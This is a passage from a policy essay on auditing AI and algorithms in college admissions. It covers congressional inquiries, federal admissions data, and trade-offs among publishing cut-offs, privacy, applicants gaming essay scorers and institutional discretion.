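On 7 September 2026, the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce wrote to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to request research on AI in college admissions. The request makes no demand on any college. The chairman asked how colleges use AI to select students and award scholarships, how widespread this is, how colleges check that the results are accurate and treat applicants impartially, and how they deal with applicants who use AI to write their applications. According to the letter, some colleges say AI only supplements human review, but other reports suggest that some use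 it, or are considering it, for final decisions.

These questions could produce the first broad account of how colleges monitor their software, but they don't cover who trained it or whether a college could tell if a vendor had altered it. An earlier congressional inquiry came closer to covering these points. In October 2025, the heads of the House and Senate judiciary committees asked the College Board about nonpublic algorithms used in admissions and financial aid, according to MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025). Grassley, Jordan and colleagues sent a similar letter to EAB, which sells enrolment services, asking for the purpose of each algorithm, who created it, what data trained it and which colleges use it. The lawmakers were worried about price-fixing, and a news report posted by the House Judiciary Committee quotes their concern that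 colleges might be "delegating their decision making to a software or algorithm". But an auditor would need the same information about makers, training data and customers to trace bias in one vendor's software across many colleges.

In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Education Department to collect more admissions data, and the department set out to gather figures by race and sex. These figures would show the make-up of both applicants and students, which the St George's inquiry lacked. They could reveal a large bias for or against a group, but an investigator would need individual records to detect a few sold places. Federal law restricts the government's collection of student-level data. The AccessLex Institute supports the College Transparency Act, a bill that would lift this restriction.

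Colleges have reason to be wary of who receives the data. Binkley (2026) reports in *Trump officials went after dozens of colleges* that the Trump administration investigated dozens of campuses in 2025 and cut federal funding unless they followed its agenda. An agency with views about whom a college should admit is a poor choice for a neutral auditor, even if its statistics are sound.

### Privacy, gaming and discretion

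*Should elite colleges share academic cutoffs for admissions?* (McLean, 2026) reports that Stanford, Duke, MIT and the eight Ivy League universities do not publish minimum academic requirements. Such minimums are common at public colleges that admit most applicants. A Yale faculty committee criticised the university's silence, saying it leaves "applicants scrambling to second-guess what the university wants."

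A minimum of this kind is a weaker check than the cut-offs in Hakimov and Raghavan's work, because it is the lowest score the college will consider, not the lowest score that would win a place. A college that admits somebody below its published minimum has to explain the exception. But most applicants refused by a selective college score far above any plausible minimum, so they can't learn from it why they were refused.

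Privacy is a serious reason not to publish individual records, but only a weak reason not to publish a cut-off, unless very few people are admitted. In the example with three schools, North admits only Ben, so publishing its cut-off would reveal his score. A rule with a low auditability index also protects privacy, because proving fraud in court requires disclosing only two people's records instead of everyone's.

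How easily applicants can game admissions decisions depends on what the college publishes and when. Knowing last year's cut-off gives applicants a target but doesn't help them fake a grade. If the college published the rules its essay scorer follows, however, coaches would soon teach students to write for them. The college can instead keep those rules secret, commit to them before the deadline, and show them only to an auditor.

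Selective colleges' main objection to checks is that they would lose discretion. They want to weigh an unusual life or an uneven transcript in ways no formula captures, and a cut-off makes little sense when there is no single score. That is a fair argument against having to publish a formula, but not against re-scoring a sample of essays, testing the software with matched pairs of applications, or asking staff to record the reason for an exception before the decision goes out. If a college refuses those checks too, applicants have to trust its insiders, and at St George's the insiders who knew about the bias kept quiet for years.
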